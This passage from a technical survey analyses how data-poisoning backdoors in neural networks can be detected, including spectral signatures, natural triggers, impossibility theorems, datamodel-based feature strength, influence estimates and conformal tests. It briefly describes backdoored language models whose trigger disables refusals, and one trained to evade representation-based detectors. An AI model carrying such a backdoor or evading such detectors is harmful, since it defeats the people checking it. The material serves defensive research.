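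Wang and colleagues prove this for a fixed poison rate and leave open what happens as the rate approaches zero. In their simulation, with 100 training examples and a poison rate of 20%, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the low-variance direction, which agrees with the theorem. But that direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two class means, so we can't tell from the simulation which property mattered. On CIFAR-10, they found that WaNet and two attacks designed to reduce latent separability produced their largest shifts, measured in standard deviations, in low-variance dimensions.

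The spectral method can miss a very large separation, as a more extreme version of the earlier example with one wide and one narrow direction shows. Suppose the clean data has a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, so its standard deviation along the narrow axis is 0.1. One percent of the examples are poisoned, with the same variances but shifted by 3 units, or 30 standard deviations, along the narrow axis. The table compares three ways of scaling the data.

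| | Original data | Each axis divided by its clean spread | Each axis divided by its overall spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance along the wide axis | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance along the narrow axis, including poison | 0.099 | 9.9 | 1 |
| Distance between the group means | 3 | 30 | 9.5 |
| Direction of greatest variance | Wide axis | Narrow axis | None |

In the original data, the direction of greatest variance misses the poison completely. The lemma uses the largest clean spread, which is 10, so the shift is only 0.3σ, while the lemma requires 24σ. The poison moves the mean by 0.03, far less than the bounded-variance radius of 1. Dividing each axis by its clean spread leaves the attack and its poison rate unchanged, but the shift becomes 30σ, which meets the lemma's condition. The mean now moves by 0.3, which exceeds the new radius of 0.1.

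The last column shows why the defender needs the clean spread. The overall spread includes the variance that the poison adds, so dividing by it makes every direction look equally wide. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a constructed example in which the spectral method fails both without rescaling and with rescaling by an ordinary covariance estimate. After that rescaling, the method finds the poison's direction only by chance, which is very unlikely in a high-dimensional space.

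The spectral method still depends on the poison rate after rescaling by the clean spread. At a rate of 0.01%, the same shift of 30 standard deviations adds only 0.09 to a variance of 1, which random variation could easily hide in a real network. But rescaling also makes it possible to score each example by its own distance from the mean. Suppose the representations have 4,096 dimensions and the rescaled clean data is normal. A clean example's squared distance from the mean is then about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The shift raises this by 900 on average, or about ten standard deviations, so a poisoned example would stand out even if it were the only one in the dataset.

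That test faces the same obstacle as SPECTRE's whitening, because it needs an accurate estimate of the clean covariance. For robust estimates of a d-dimensional normal distribution from n samples, Kamath gives a sampling error of order d/√n in total variation distance, which can be at most 1. With the 5,000 examples of a CIFAR-10 class, d/√n exceeds 1 once d is above about 70, far below the 4,096 dimensions assumed here.

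## Triggers that are natural features of the data

Even a perfect estimate of the clean covariance would only tell a defender which examples are unusual. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to identify poison, because clean data contains unusual groups too and a trigger can look like one of them. Their argument goes like this:

1. Robust statistics detects corrupted examples by comparing them with a known form for the clean data, such as a bell curve.
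2. Image datasets have no known form of this kind.
3. A trigger is a feature like any other. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any property that an input either has or lacks, so "contains a red square" and "contains cat ears" are the same kind of thing.
4. Therefore, no method can single out triggers without further assumptions about the data or the attack.

The first premise is true of guarantees, but detectors can work without one. SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, although nobody had shown that the clean representations followed a bell curve. The second premise is true of images, but Tran and colleagues' lemma is about representations and requires only a limit on their variance, which a defender could estimate from trusted images. The defender still has no assurance that the clean data is free of natural groups as unusual as the poison.

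The third premise is the most important, and it relies on a very broad definition of a feature. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that any set of images counts as a feature unless we restrict which properties are allowed. Cat ears and a red square may both be features, but a red square in exactly the same place may almost never occur in clean photographs, and a defender could use that fact. So the argument rules out a detector that works on every possible trigger, but it doesn't rule out one that works on the triggers attackers actually use.

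### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues give three examples of triggers that are ordinary features. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million labeled photographs. They left the labels unchanged, which makes this a clean-label attack, and a cat in a hat labeled "cat" is a plausible training example. After training, adding a hat to an image from another class skewed the model's predictions toward "cat".

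Another example needs no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model output "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues write that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. But the altered photograph contains both a tennis ball and the original object, so if the model has to choose one label, it isn't clear that "tennis ball" is a mistake.

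As their third example, they say adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to output "deer". They cite *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), whose evidence is less direct. Liu, Lee and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that sends every image to a given class, on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model. For "deer", which was not the target class, the search produced a pattern that they say probably represents an antler.

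The result for the actual target class, "airplane", is better evidence for Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. About 60% of the time, the search produced something close to the planted trigger, a yellow rectangle. The rest of the time, it produced a pattern that looked like a wing. The method searches for patterns that control the output, and both the trigger and a real feature of airplanes do that.

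### Separable and identifiable as malicious

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images labeled "cat" in a training set show cats in hats. An attacker might have pasted the hats on, or someone might have collected the photographs from a pet costume website. If the pasted hats are realistic enough, the images could be the same in both cases. Training with the same random numbers would then produce the same network and the same representations.

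The 50 images of cats with hats might form a tight cluster, far from the other cats. An ideal observer could separate the two groups perfectly, since the total variation distance between them is 1. But the distance between the attacker's dataset and the innocent one would be 0, so nobody could tell from the data whether the 50 images were malicious.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an observer who knows the trigger can detect any successful attack. That test compares poisoned data with clean data that doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger. The costume photographs would teach the model the same association between hats and cats, so the test would give the same result for the photographs and the poisoned data.

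Khaddaj and colleagues used pasted hats that fall short of this ideal case. They describe the images as at least somewhat realistic and suggest that more careful editing could make them look unmodified, even to a person. A defender might therefore find the hats by looking for signs of editing. Those signs would be evidence of how someone made the images, which a cluster of representations doesn't provide.

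### Natural features that an attacker plants

The best experimental tests of natural triggers use real objects. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for objects that often appear together in existing photographs, such as jeans and motorcycles. They relabeled photographs containing the trigger object as a target class, without changing the images. On Open Images, a large collection of photographs with several labels each, the attack success rate was 68%. Accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor.

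Activation clustering found about 10% of the poisoned examples. Spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the flagged images and retraining the model reduced the attack success rate by only 4% on average.

The poison rate makes it hard to conclude from these results that natural triggers leave little trace. A fifth of the training data was poisoned, and most of the datasets had ten classes. If the classes were equally large, poisoned examples made up about 71% of the target class, but the spectral method assumes that they are a minority. Even if it had removed 65% of the poisoned examples and no clean images, the target class would still have been about 47% poisoned, so it isn't surprising that the backdoor survived.

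*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), an earlier study by Wenger and some of the same coauthors, has the same problem. It used objects such as sunglasses and bandanas as triggers for face recognition. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned examples, depending on the object, and retraining reduced the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. But poisoned examples made up a quarter of the training data, which would be about 77% of the target class if the ten classes were equally large.

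The study also compared neuron activations for clean and triggered inputs and found correlations ranging from 0.33 to 0.86. Wenger's team suggest that the objects may already be part of the feature space of clean images. This is plausible, but a high correlation doesn't rule out separation, since the two groups can have similar activations in most neurons and still differ clearly in a few.

The same experiments suggest that a natural object must affect features the network uses in order to work as a trigger. Earrings were much less effective than sunglasses or bandanas, which the team traced to their position, because the networks relied mostly on features within the face. Other triggers also became less effective when the team moved them off the face. But the change a trigger causes in those features doesn't have to be unusual for clean data.

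We can't tell from this whether hats would separate at a low poison rate. Separation may be weaker than in a dirty-label attack because the labels are correct. If the hats did separate, deleting 50 of 1,000 cat images would probably reduce overall accuracy only slightly. Deleting them would do more harm if some were genuine photographs and the model needed to recognize cats in hats.

### Correlations that nobody planted

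The tennis ball and the antlers are features of the classes themselves. It is more worrying when a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany a class. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and say attackers can potentially exploit them just like planted backdoors.

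Natural backdoors seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of them in 56 normally trained models available online, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as a single class. In a movie review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

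Tao and colleagues found these triggers by searching for patterns that worked, so some may not be recognizable features of the data. They attribute the backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets, and partly to model design and training. These models have no poisoned examples to separate. If natural backdoors count as backdoors, the thesis that successful backdoors leave separable poisoned examples is false for them. Its proponents can avoid this by limiting the thesis to backdoors that someone planted, but a scanner that looks only at a model's behavior can't distinguish those from natural ones.

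Removing outliers could even make a model rely more on a natural correlation. If most photographs of cows show grass, the outliers in the "cow" class are cows on beaches or roads. The model learns from those examples not to rely on grass, so deleting them would strengthen the shortcut. A better remedy is to collect more varied data or retrain the model against the triggers. Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the natural backdoors they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

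### Rare but legitimate groups

Genuine photographs of cats in hats, or of an unusual breed of dog, may also separate clearly from the rest of their class. This separation reflects real variety in the class, and the group does not necessarily let anyone control the model's output.

Removing such a group can make the model less accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs to generalize appear in only a few training examples. For instance, adding one image of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed. Deleting the few images of the breed in the training set would lower that accuracy, although average accuracy might barely change if the breed is also rare in the test set.

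### The no-free-lunch theorem

Khaddaj and colleagues emphasize how little anyone knows about clean images. The no-free-lunch theorem of Pichler and colleagues shows that even complete knowledge of the clean distribution isn't enough if the attack can be anything. They distinguish four types of detector, all of which have to decide whether someone poisoned the training data:

| Detector | Information available |
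| --- | --- |
| Type 0 | The trained model and some extra clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training data and some extra clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution |
| Type 3 | The training data and the exact clean and backdoor distributions |

Each type can do at least as well as the one before it. Type 3 is the ideal observer whose error depends on the expected poison count. The theorem limits Type 2, so it also limits Types 0 and 1, however many clean examples they have.

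The detector must work for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, where β can be very small. An error rate of at most α in every case then requires a training set of size

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α))),

where |X| is the number of possible examples and the logarithms are natural. If |X| is infinite, no finite N is large enough for any α below one half, so no detector can guarantee better than guessing.

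Suppose clean data is drawn uniformly from a huge set of images. An attacker randomly picks a tiny fraction of the set, a pool of M images, and draws the poisoned examples from it. An observer who knew the pool could recognize a poisoned example almost perfectly, because a clean example would hardly ever come from it. But the detector has no access to the pool, and each poisoned example looks like an ordinary draw from the whole set. The only clue is that some images may appear more than once.

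This is the birthday problem, in which repeats become likely only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the pool's size. With a pool of a trillion images and 50,000 draws, the chance of any repeat is about 0.1%. The theorem's proof gives an average error of at least 49.8% in this case, even if every training example comes from the pool. If the set of possible images is infinite, the attacker can make the pool as large as they like.

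The square root also explains the enormous sample sizes for finite sets. With α = 10% and β = 0.001, the minimum is more than 10^181,252 examples for ImageNet-sized images, more than a billion for Adult (a table of census records), and only about 60 for Iris (a small table of flower measurements). Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible with enough data, but their guarantee for Iris requires more than 40 trillion examples.

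### What the worst case leaves out

The theorem requires one detector to work on every kind of clean data, including images in which each pixel is random. Real photographs are far more structured, and similar ones tend to have similar representations, so a detector can learn from a hundred different photographs that show the same hat. The random images in the proof have no useful similarities, so a detector can find the attack only if an image repeats exactly.

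The result would still hold if the data were known to consist of photographs. The attacker in the proof could draw from a huge random pool of ordinary photographs instead, and the detector would fail for the same reason. But those photographs would have no trigger in common, so they wouldn't give the attacker control over the model. The theorem doesn't require the backdoor to work, which is its main limitation as evidence about successful backdoors.

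Pichler and colleagues simulated an attack that evaded a particular detector. The simulation used 150 training examples, half of them poisoned on average, and the attack moved the classifier's decision boundary. The detector tested whether the data along one fixed direction fitted the clean distribution, and the result was not significant (p = 0.24). The attacker knew which direction the detector used, and a different test might have found the backdoor.

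### Testing the replies on the hats

Defenders can make some assumptions about the data because they know what the labels are supposed to mean. That knowledge would expose the poison in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, where photographs of motorcycles can be labeled "guitar". In Improta's attack on code models, which had no explicit trigger, knowledge of security flaws likewise exposed more poison than the representations did. But knowing what the labels mean doesn't expose the cats in hats, because their labels are correct.

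Knowing the labels does help in another way, since a model should still label a dog as a dog when it wears a hat. A defender can add hats to photographs of dogs and see whether the model outputs "cat", but the difficulty is knowing to try hats. If the model does output "cat", it needs fixing, whether or not anyone planted the problem.

Trusted clean data could help a defender discover this. If 5% of the cats in the training data wear hats but hats are very rare in the trusted data, the difference is suspicious. However, a sample of 30 trusted cats would contain no hats about 21% of the time even if 5% were the natural rate. The defender would need 59 cats to bring that chance below 5%, or about 300 if only 1% of the training cats wore hats. A defender who checked 1,000 unrelated features at the 5% level would also expect about 50 false alarms. Even a real difference might only mean that the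 two sets of photographs came from different websites.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small set of labeled clean examples to check whether a possible trigger found by another scanner is natural. If the trigger turns one class into another, EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations distinguish the two classes, and the smallest set that distinguishes images with the trigger from images without it. If the two sets overlap substantially, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. In one clean model, for example, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons with different symbols in the center. Two scanners wrongly reported a backdoor after finding a pattern that resembled one of the symbols.

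In one round of a backdoor detection competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Across three rounds, EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of one scanner's false alarms, while increasing missed backdoors by up to 30%. Even so, most alarms could still be false if planted backdoors are rare. If 1% of models had a planted backdoor, and a scanner caught all of them but also flagged 40% of clean models, only about 2.5% of its alarms would be correct. Removing 78% of the false alarms without missing any backdoors would raise that to about 10%.

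In the hat example, EX-RAY's result would depend on the trusted images. If they contained no cats in hats, it would probably classify the hat as planted, even if the training photographs came from a costume website and nobody had planted anything. If they contained many, the hat might be one of the features that distinguished cats from dogs, and EX-RAY could classify it as natural. Liu, Shen and colleagues say the distinction matters because model creators shouldn't be blamed for inevitable natural backdoors, and because planted backdoors are easier to remove. But their method tests whether a trigger resembles the normal difference between classes, not whether someone planted it.

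Defenders can also restrict the attacks they consider. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defenders of language models must do this, because ordinary models already have many behaviors that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given the phrase "Respond Spanish:". They therefore assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do and has access to the model but not its training data.

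The planted trigger was hard to identify even with that knowledge. Searching the vocabulary for words that stopped models from refusing harmful requests often turned up the trigger, but also many other words that worked. A standard method for optimizing prompts found other ways to bypass refusals but never recovered the trigger. A method that also used the curvature of the model's output recovered it 42% of the time.

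In the hat example, knowing that the attacker's target class is "cat" would narrow the search to features that push images toward that label, which might include whiskers, pointed ears, cat beds and hats. Knowing the intended labels would rule out whiskers and ears but leave both cat beds and hats, though the attacker planted only the hats. Assuming that triggers are small could rule out the hat, so Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

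## Detecting poison by its effect on training

Poisoned examples might leave a trace in their effect on a model even if they leave none in its representations. In the two-dimensional network that maps marked airplanes onto birds, no statistic of the last layer separates the two groups. But retraining the network without the 500 marked airplanes would stop it from labeling marked airplanes "bird", while retraining it without 500 ordinary birds would change very little. The revised thesis is that every successful poisoning attack leaves a trace of this kind, since the backdoor exists only because of the poisoned examples.

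This is clearly true of the poisoned examples as a group. The difficulty is finding the group without knowing the trigger.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues measure how much each feature changes the model. A feature's support is the set of training examples that have it, which for a trigger includes all the poisoned examples. Suppose someone trains many networks on random subsets of the data. The output function g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature, using only networks that trained on exactly k other examples with it. The output is a margin, the score for the example's given label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

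s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

An effective backdoor must be strong at some k. A network trained without poisoned examples hasn't learned to link the trigger to the attacker's label, so g(0) is low, while g(p) is high because the attack works when all p poisoned examples are included. The strengths from k = 0 to k = p − 1 add up to g(p) − g(0), so at least one must be as large as the average, (g(p) − g(0))/p. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same point with the mean value theorem.

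If 500 poisoned examples raise the margin from −5 to 5, their average strength is 0.02. If 50 are enough for the same rise, it is 0.2. An attack that succeeds with fewer poisoned examples therefore needs a larger effect from each one, so a small attack need not be harder to detect by strength, although rare natural features can be strong too. The spectral lemma, by contrast, requires more separation as the poison rate falls.

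The detection method needs a stronger assumption. If each random subset contains a share α of the data, it contains about αp poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that at this point the trigger is stronger, by at least some δ > 0, than every other feature with p examples:

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ.

A successful backdoor trigger isn't necessarily the strongest feature in the training data, where strength is how much one more example with the feature raises the margin. If 500 examples are poisoned, subsets of half the data contain about k = 250 of them. If the margin rises steadily from −5 to 5 as all 500 are added, the trigger's strength at k = 250 is 0.02. If the first 100 each add 0.1 and the rest add nothing, its strength at k = 250 is zero. The attack works equally well in both cases, but in the second, any natural feature with 500 examples and a strength of 0.01 would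 be stronger than the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger feature would itself be a more effective trigger, so there would be no reason for a defense to single out the attacker's trigger. But s(αp) measures only the gain from one more example, so the saturated trigger has no strength left even though it fully controls the output. A strong natural feature, such as the body shape of a rare dog breed, may also be hard to add to other images.

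The mean-value argument is also weaker for clean-label attacks, because a marked photograph of a real bird has a high margin for "bird" even when the model is trained without poison. The attack can therefore succeed on marked airplanes without a large increase in g.

### Estimating strength with datamodels

Calculating g(k) directly requires knowing which examples have the feature. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this with datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel predicts a network's output on one example z from the list of examples it trained on. It gives every training example i a weight and adds up the weights of those in the subset S′:

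E[f(z; S′)] ≈ Σ w_z(i), summed over the examples i in S′.

To fit the weights, researchers train many networks on random subsets, record each network's output on z and run a linear regression.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that accurate datamodels are enough to estimate the strength of any feature at αp. For each example with the feature, the calculation starts with the mean weight that the example's datamodel assigns to training examples with the feature and subtracts the mean weight it assigns to those without it. The average of these differences is approximately the feature's strength. A strong trigger therefore appears as a group of training examples that raise one another's margins more than the rest of the data does.

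They also prove that the best-scoring group of size p is exactly the set of poisoned examples if δ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error. This condition is hard to meet if any set of p examples counts as a feature. Swapping one of 500 poisoned examples for a clean one produces another such set, whose strength is 0.4% lower if only poisoned examples affect each other. So δ can't exceed 0.4% of the trigger's strength. The datamodels would have to be extremely accurate for the proof to apply, though finding most of the poisoned examples is much easier.

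An exact search is also impractical. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in feasible time, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start from a random group and swap examples in and out until the total stops improving. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120, and score each example by how often it ends up in a group, giving more weight to small groups. Then they delete the 10% of the training set with the highest scores. Their proof covers only the exact search.

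### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks and trained 100,000 small ResNets for each, usually on random halves of the data. Training took about a day per attack on 16 GPUs. In the table, AUC measures how well the scores rank poisoned examples above clean ones, as a percentage, so 50 is chance. The first AUC column uses estimates of the trigger's strength calculated with the true list of poisoned examples, and the second uses the search scores, which a defender could calculate. The last three columns give attack success after removal and retraining.

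| Setting | Attack and poison rate | Attack success before removal | AUC, poison known | AUC, search score | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Feature strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 87.9% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 96.4% | 60.9, then 99.3 | 92.3 | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 50.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
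| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 99.2% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5 | Clean-label, 1.5% | 15.7% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6 | Clean-label, 5% | 58.6% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 7 | Simpler clean-label, 5% | 26.1% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8 | Simpler clean-label, 10% | 50.6% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The dirty-label rates are shares of the whole dataset, so 1.5% and 5% correspond to about 13% and 34% of the target class. The clean-label rates are probably shares of the target class, because 10% of CIFAR-10 would be every image in that class.

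In Setting 2, the backdoor saturated. Random halves of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images each, and adding more no longer changed the output on triggered images. The trigger's strength was essentially zero and the AUC was only 60.9, although the full attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. When Khaddaj and colleagues retrained on 30% subsets of the data, with about 750 poisoned images each, the AUC rose to 99.3. They diagnosed the problem by plotting the trigger's effect, but a defender wouldn't know the trigger. A defender could try several subset sizes, as Ilyas and colleagues do for datamodels in general, but would then have to decide which result to trust.

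The high values in the first AUC column show that poisoned examples strongly affect one another, but they don't rule out a natural group that does so to the same degree, so they support the strongest-feature assumption less than they seem to. The search scores are a better test, because the search could have selected a natural feature instead. Their AUC was above 90 in six of the eight settings, and removal was effective in all eight. In setting 3, attack success fell from 50.5% to 1.2% even though the AUC was 74.4. Removal can work despite a lower AUC because AUC summarizes the whole ranking, while removal only requires enough of the poison to be in the top 10%.

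In setting 1, networks retrained after feature-strength removal correctly classified 85.1% of triggered inputs, compared with 31.0% for spectral signatures, 20.2% for SPECTRE, 19.7% for activation clustering and 19.9% with no defense. The poor results of the other three defenses don't show that the representations lacked a separable trace. SPECTRE did far better in Qi and colleagues' tests, which used different attacks and networks and lower poison rates.

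ISPL, or inverse self-paced learning, did about as well as feature strength in the first six settings and reduced accuracy on clean inputs less, by under one percentage point compared with 1.6 to 3.3 for feature strength. Feature strength clearly did better on the two simpler clean-label attacks. Jin, Sun and Rinard designed ISPL around a different assumption, that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. ISPL's success supports the broader idea that poison is detectable from its effect on training, but not the claim that the trigger must be the strongest feature.

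Only settings 1, 2 and 4 had attack success rates above 80%, so most of the table covers backdoors that many researchers wouldn't call successful. None of the eight settings used a natural trigger such as a hat. If hats were the strongest feature in a dataset, the method would delete images of cats wearing hats whether or not an attacker had added them.

### Influence without retraining

Training 100,000 copies of a large language model is infeasible, so researchers try to estimate each example's influence from a single trained model. They often do this by comparing gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights. These estimates have a poor record of detecting backdoors. In a test on the language model Qwen3-8B, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that four versions of gradient similarity found between 11% and 22% of the poisoned examples, compared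 with 10.5% for random removal. Similarity between representations found 49% on average, so in this test the examples' positions in representation space were a better guide to which were poisoned than their estimated influence.

Other estimates have worked much better. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 5% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples was poisoned. Gradient-based methods again did poorly, but a method that traces gradients through the model's representations identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports that when 1% of the training set was poisoned, influence-based methods did poorly, while a measure based on information theory found nearly all the relevant examples. Both tests started from an input that had already activated the backdoor, which makes a defender's task much easier.

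The poisoned examples caused the backdoor, so the failures show that common ways of estimating influence can miss influential examples. One possible reason is the same saturation that made the first test fail in setting 2. A model that already fits the poisoned examples has little left to learn from each one.

Influence can also help detect triggered inputs after training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on a new input changes. If the input is clean, its loss should rise and fall with the loss on some trusted examples. The losses should move together less for a triggered input, because the model reaches its answer in a different way.

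Keenan and colleagues' theoretical argument is that a backdoor must use directions in weight space that hardly affect the model's behavior on clean inputs, because the attacker needs to leave clean accuracy intact. Changes in those directions would then separate triggered inputs from trusted ones. This doesn't follow in every case. The network that classifies marked airplanes as birds uses the same output weights for marked airplanes and real birds, so their losses would partly move together. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation between the two sets of directions is too strong an assumption.

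The method still did well in practice. On image models with a 5% poison rate, it scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best competing method, on a measure that combines the fall in attack success with any loss of clean accuracy. A score of 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. With 0.1% poison, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. This may partly reflect failed attacks, because an attack that works 30% of the time can't produce a score above 0.65. In backdoored language models, the AUC was at least 98% throughout, including for a model that an attacker had trained to evade representation-based detectors.

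### A theorem about effective poisoning

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make a much more general claim in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They argue that any effective poisoning attack is detectable simply because it is effective, however much computing power the attacker has.

They build on conformal prediction, which attaches error guarantees to a model's predictions. Given an input and a possible label, it compares how badly the pair fits the model with how badly a set of reference examples fit. The p-value is the share of reference examples that fit at least as badly as the pair, so a low p-value means the label is implausible. The prediction set at threshold ε contains every label with a p-value above ε. If the input and the reference examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label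 with probability at least 1 − ε.

Esfandiari and colleagues define poisoning as a possibly random procedure that selects some examples from a clean dataset and changes their inputs and labels. They compare a network trained on the clean dataset with one trained on the poisoned version. For a threshold r, the attack is effective on a triggered input if two conditions hold:

- The clean-trained network gives the attacker's label a p-value that is below r and below the p-value of the correct label.
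- The poison-trained network gives the attacker's label a p-value above r, and every other label a p-value of r or less.

The Conformal Separability Test looks for this kind of disagreement. For each label, it takes the smaller of the two networks' p-values, and then it takes the largest of these across all the labels. If the result is no greater than the threshold, the two prediction sets have no label in common and the test flags the input. Here are possible p-values for a marked airplane, leaving out the other eight labels:

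| | Airplane | Bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean-trained network | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Poison-trained network | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The result is 0.02, so the test flags the image at a threshold of 0.05. On an unmarked airplane, both networks should give "airplane" a high p-value.

The first half of the proof follows almost immediately from the definition of an effective attack. If an attack is effective at threshold r, the poison-trained network's prediction set contains only the attacker's label and the clean-trained network's set excludes it, so the sets can't overlap. The second half shows that non-overlapping sets are rare without poisoning. If the two sets are independent, both contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)², so the test flags at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of clean inputs, or 9.75% at ε = 0.05.

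The independence assumption can't hold as stated, because both sequences of data in the proof end with the same test input. But the result hardly depends on it. Each set omits the correct label with probability at most ε, so the probability that at least one does is at most 2ε. For ε = 5%, this bound is 10%, compared with 9.75% under independence.

The theorem itself guarantees only that, at ε = 0.05, the test flags more than 9.75% of triggered inputs, and the excess could be arbitrarily small. Esfandiari and colleagues describe this as detection "better than pure guessing". The guarantee is stronger for stronger attacks. If an attack meets their definition on 90% of triggered inputs at this threshold, the test flags at least 90% of triggered inputs and at most about 10% of clean inputs.

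### What the test requires and how it performed

The test requires a training set known to be clean. A defender who has one could use the network trained on it, so the test is most useful when a dataset that was once clean has since changed, as with a new snapshot of a website. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data is necessary.

They tested a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with 500 triggered and 500 clean inputs that the networks had not seen in training. These are the results at a threshold of 0.05, with poison rates given as shares of the whole dataset:

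| Poison rate | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: triggered inputs missed | CIFAR-10: false alarms | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: triggered inputs missed | GTSRB: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
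| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Detection improved along with attack success, as the theorem predicts, and false alarms stayed far below the 10% limit. The lowest poisoning rates understate the total number of images poisoned, because Esfandiari and colleagues chose new images to poison on every pass through the data. At a rate of 0.01% on CIFAR-10, about five images were poisoned at a time, but up to about 1,000 different ones were poisoned over 200 passes.

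On GTSRB at 0.01%, the attack failed on about 12% of triggered inputs, but the test missed 27.5%. The test must therefore have missed many inputs on which the attack succeeded. This is possible because an attack succeeds if the attacker's label has the highest score, whereas the theorem's definition also requires every other label to be implausible.

### Compatibility with the no-free-lunch theorem

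Esfandiari and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem of Pichler and colleagues, which rules out a detector that works against every attack. The changes to the data in the no-free-lunch proof don't have to give anyone control over the model. Esfandiari and colleagues' theorem covers only the detection of effective attacks, and their definition of an effective attack excludes changes that give no control.

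The test also has a triggered input to examine, and the two networks should agree on ordinary inputs. The guarantee therefore resembles the earlier result for an observer who already has the trigger.

In a dirty-label attack, the training data already contains the triggered inputs the test needs. A clean-trained network would label the 500 marked airplanes "airplane" and a poison-trained network would label them "bird", so a defender could run the test on every training example, though it would also flag some ordinary labeling mistakes. In a clean-label attack, both networks would label the poisoned birds "bird", so the defender would still need a triggered image from another class.

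The definition also excludes many natural triggers. If a clean-trained network already outputs "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a photograph, the first condition fails, so there is no effective attack to detect.

### The RPP certificate

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee for individual poisoned examples without needing a second network trained on clean data. They train a preliminary model on the suspect data, add random noise to each example and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. A strong trigger should keep the prediction stable, so the method flags examples whose probabilities change unusually little. It sets the threshold using a small set of clean examples, 100 in most tests.

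Their theorem guarantees detection if the trigger δ, here the change it makes to the pixels, has a length of at least

σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

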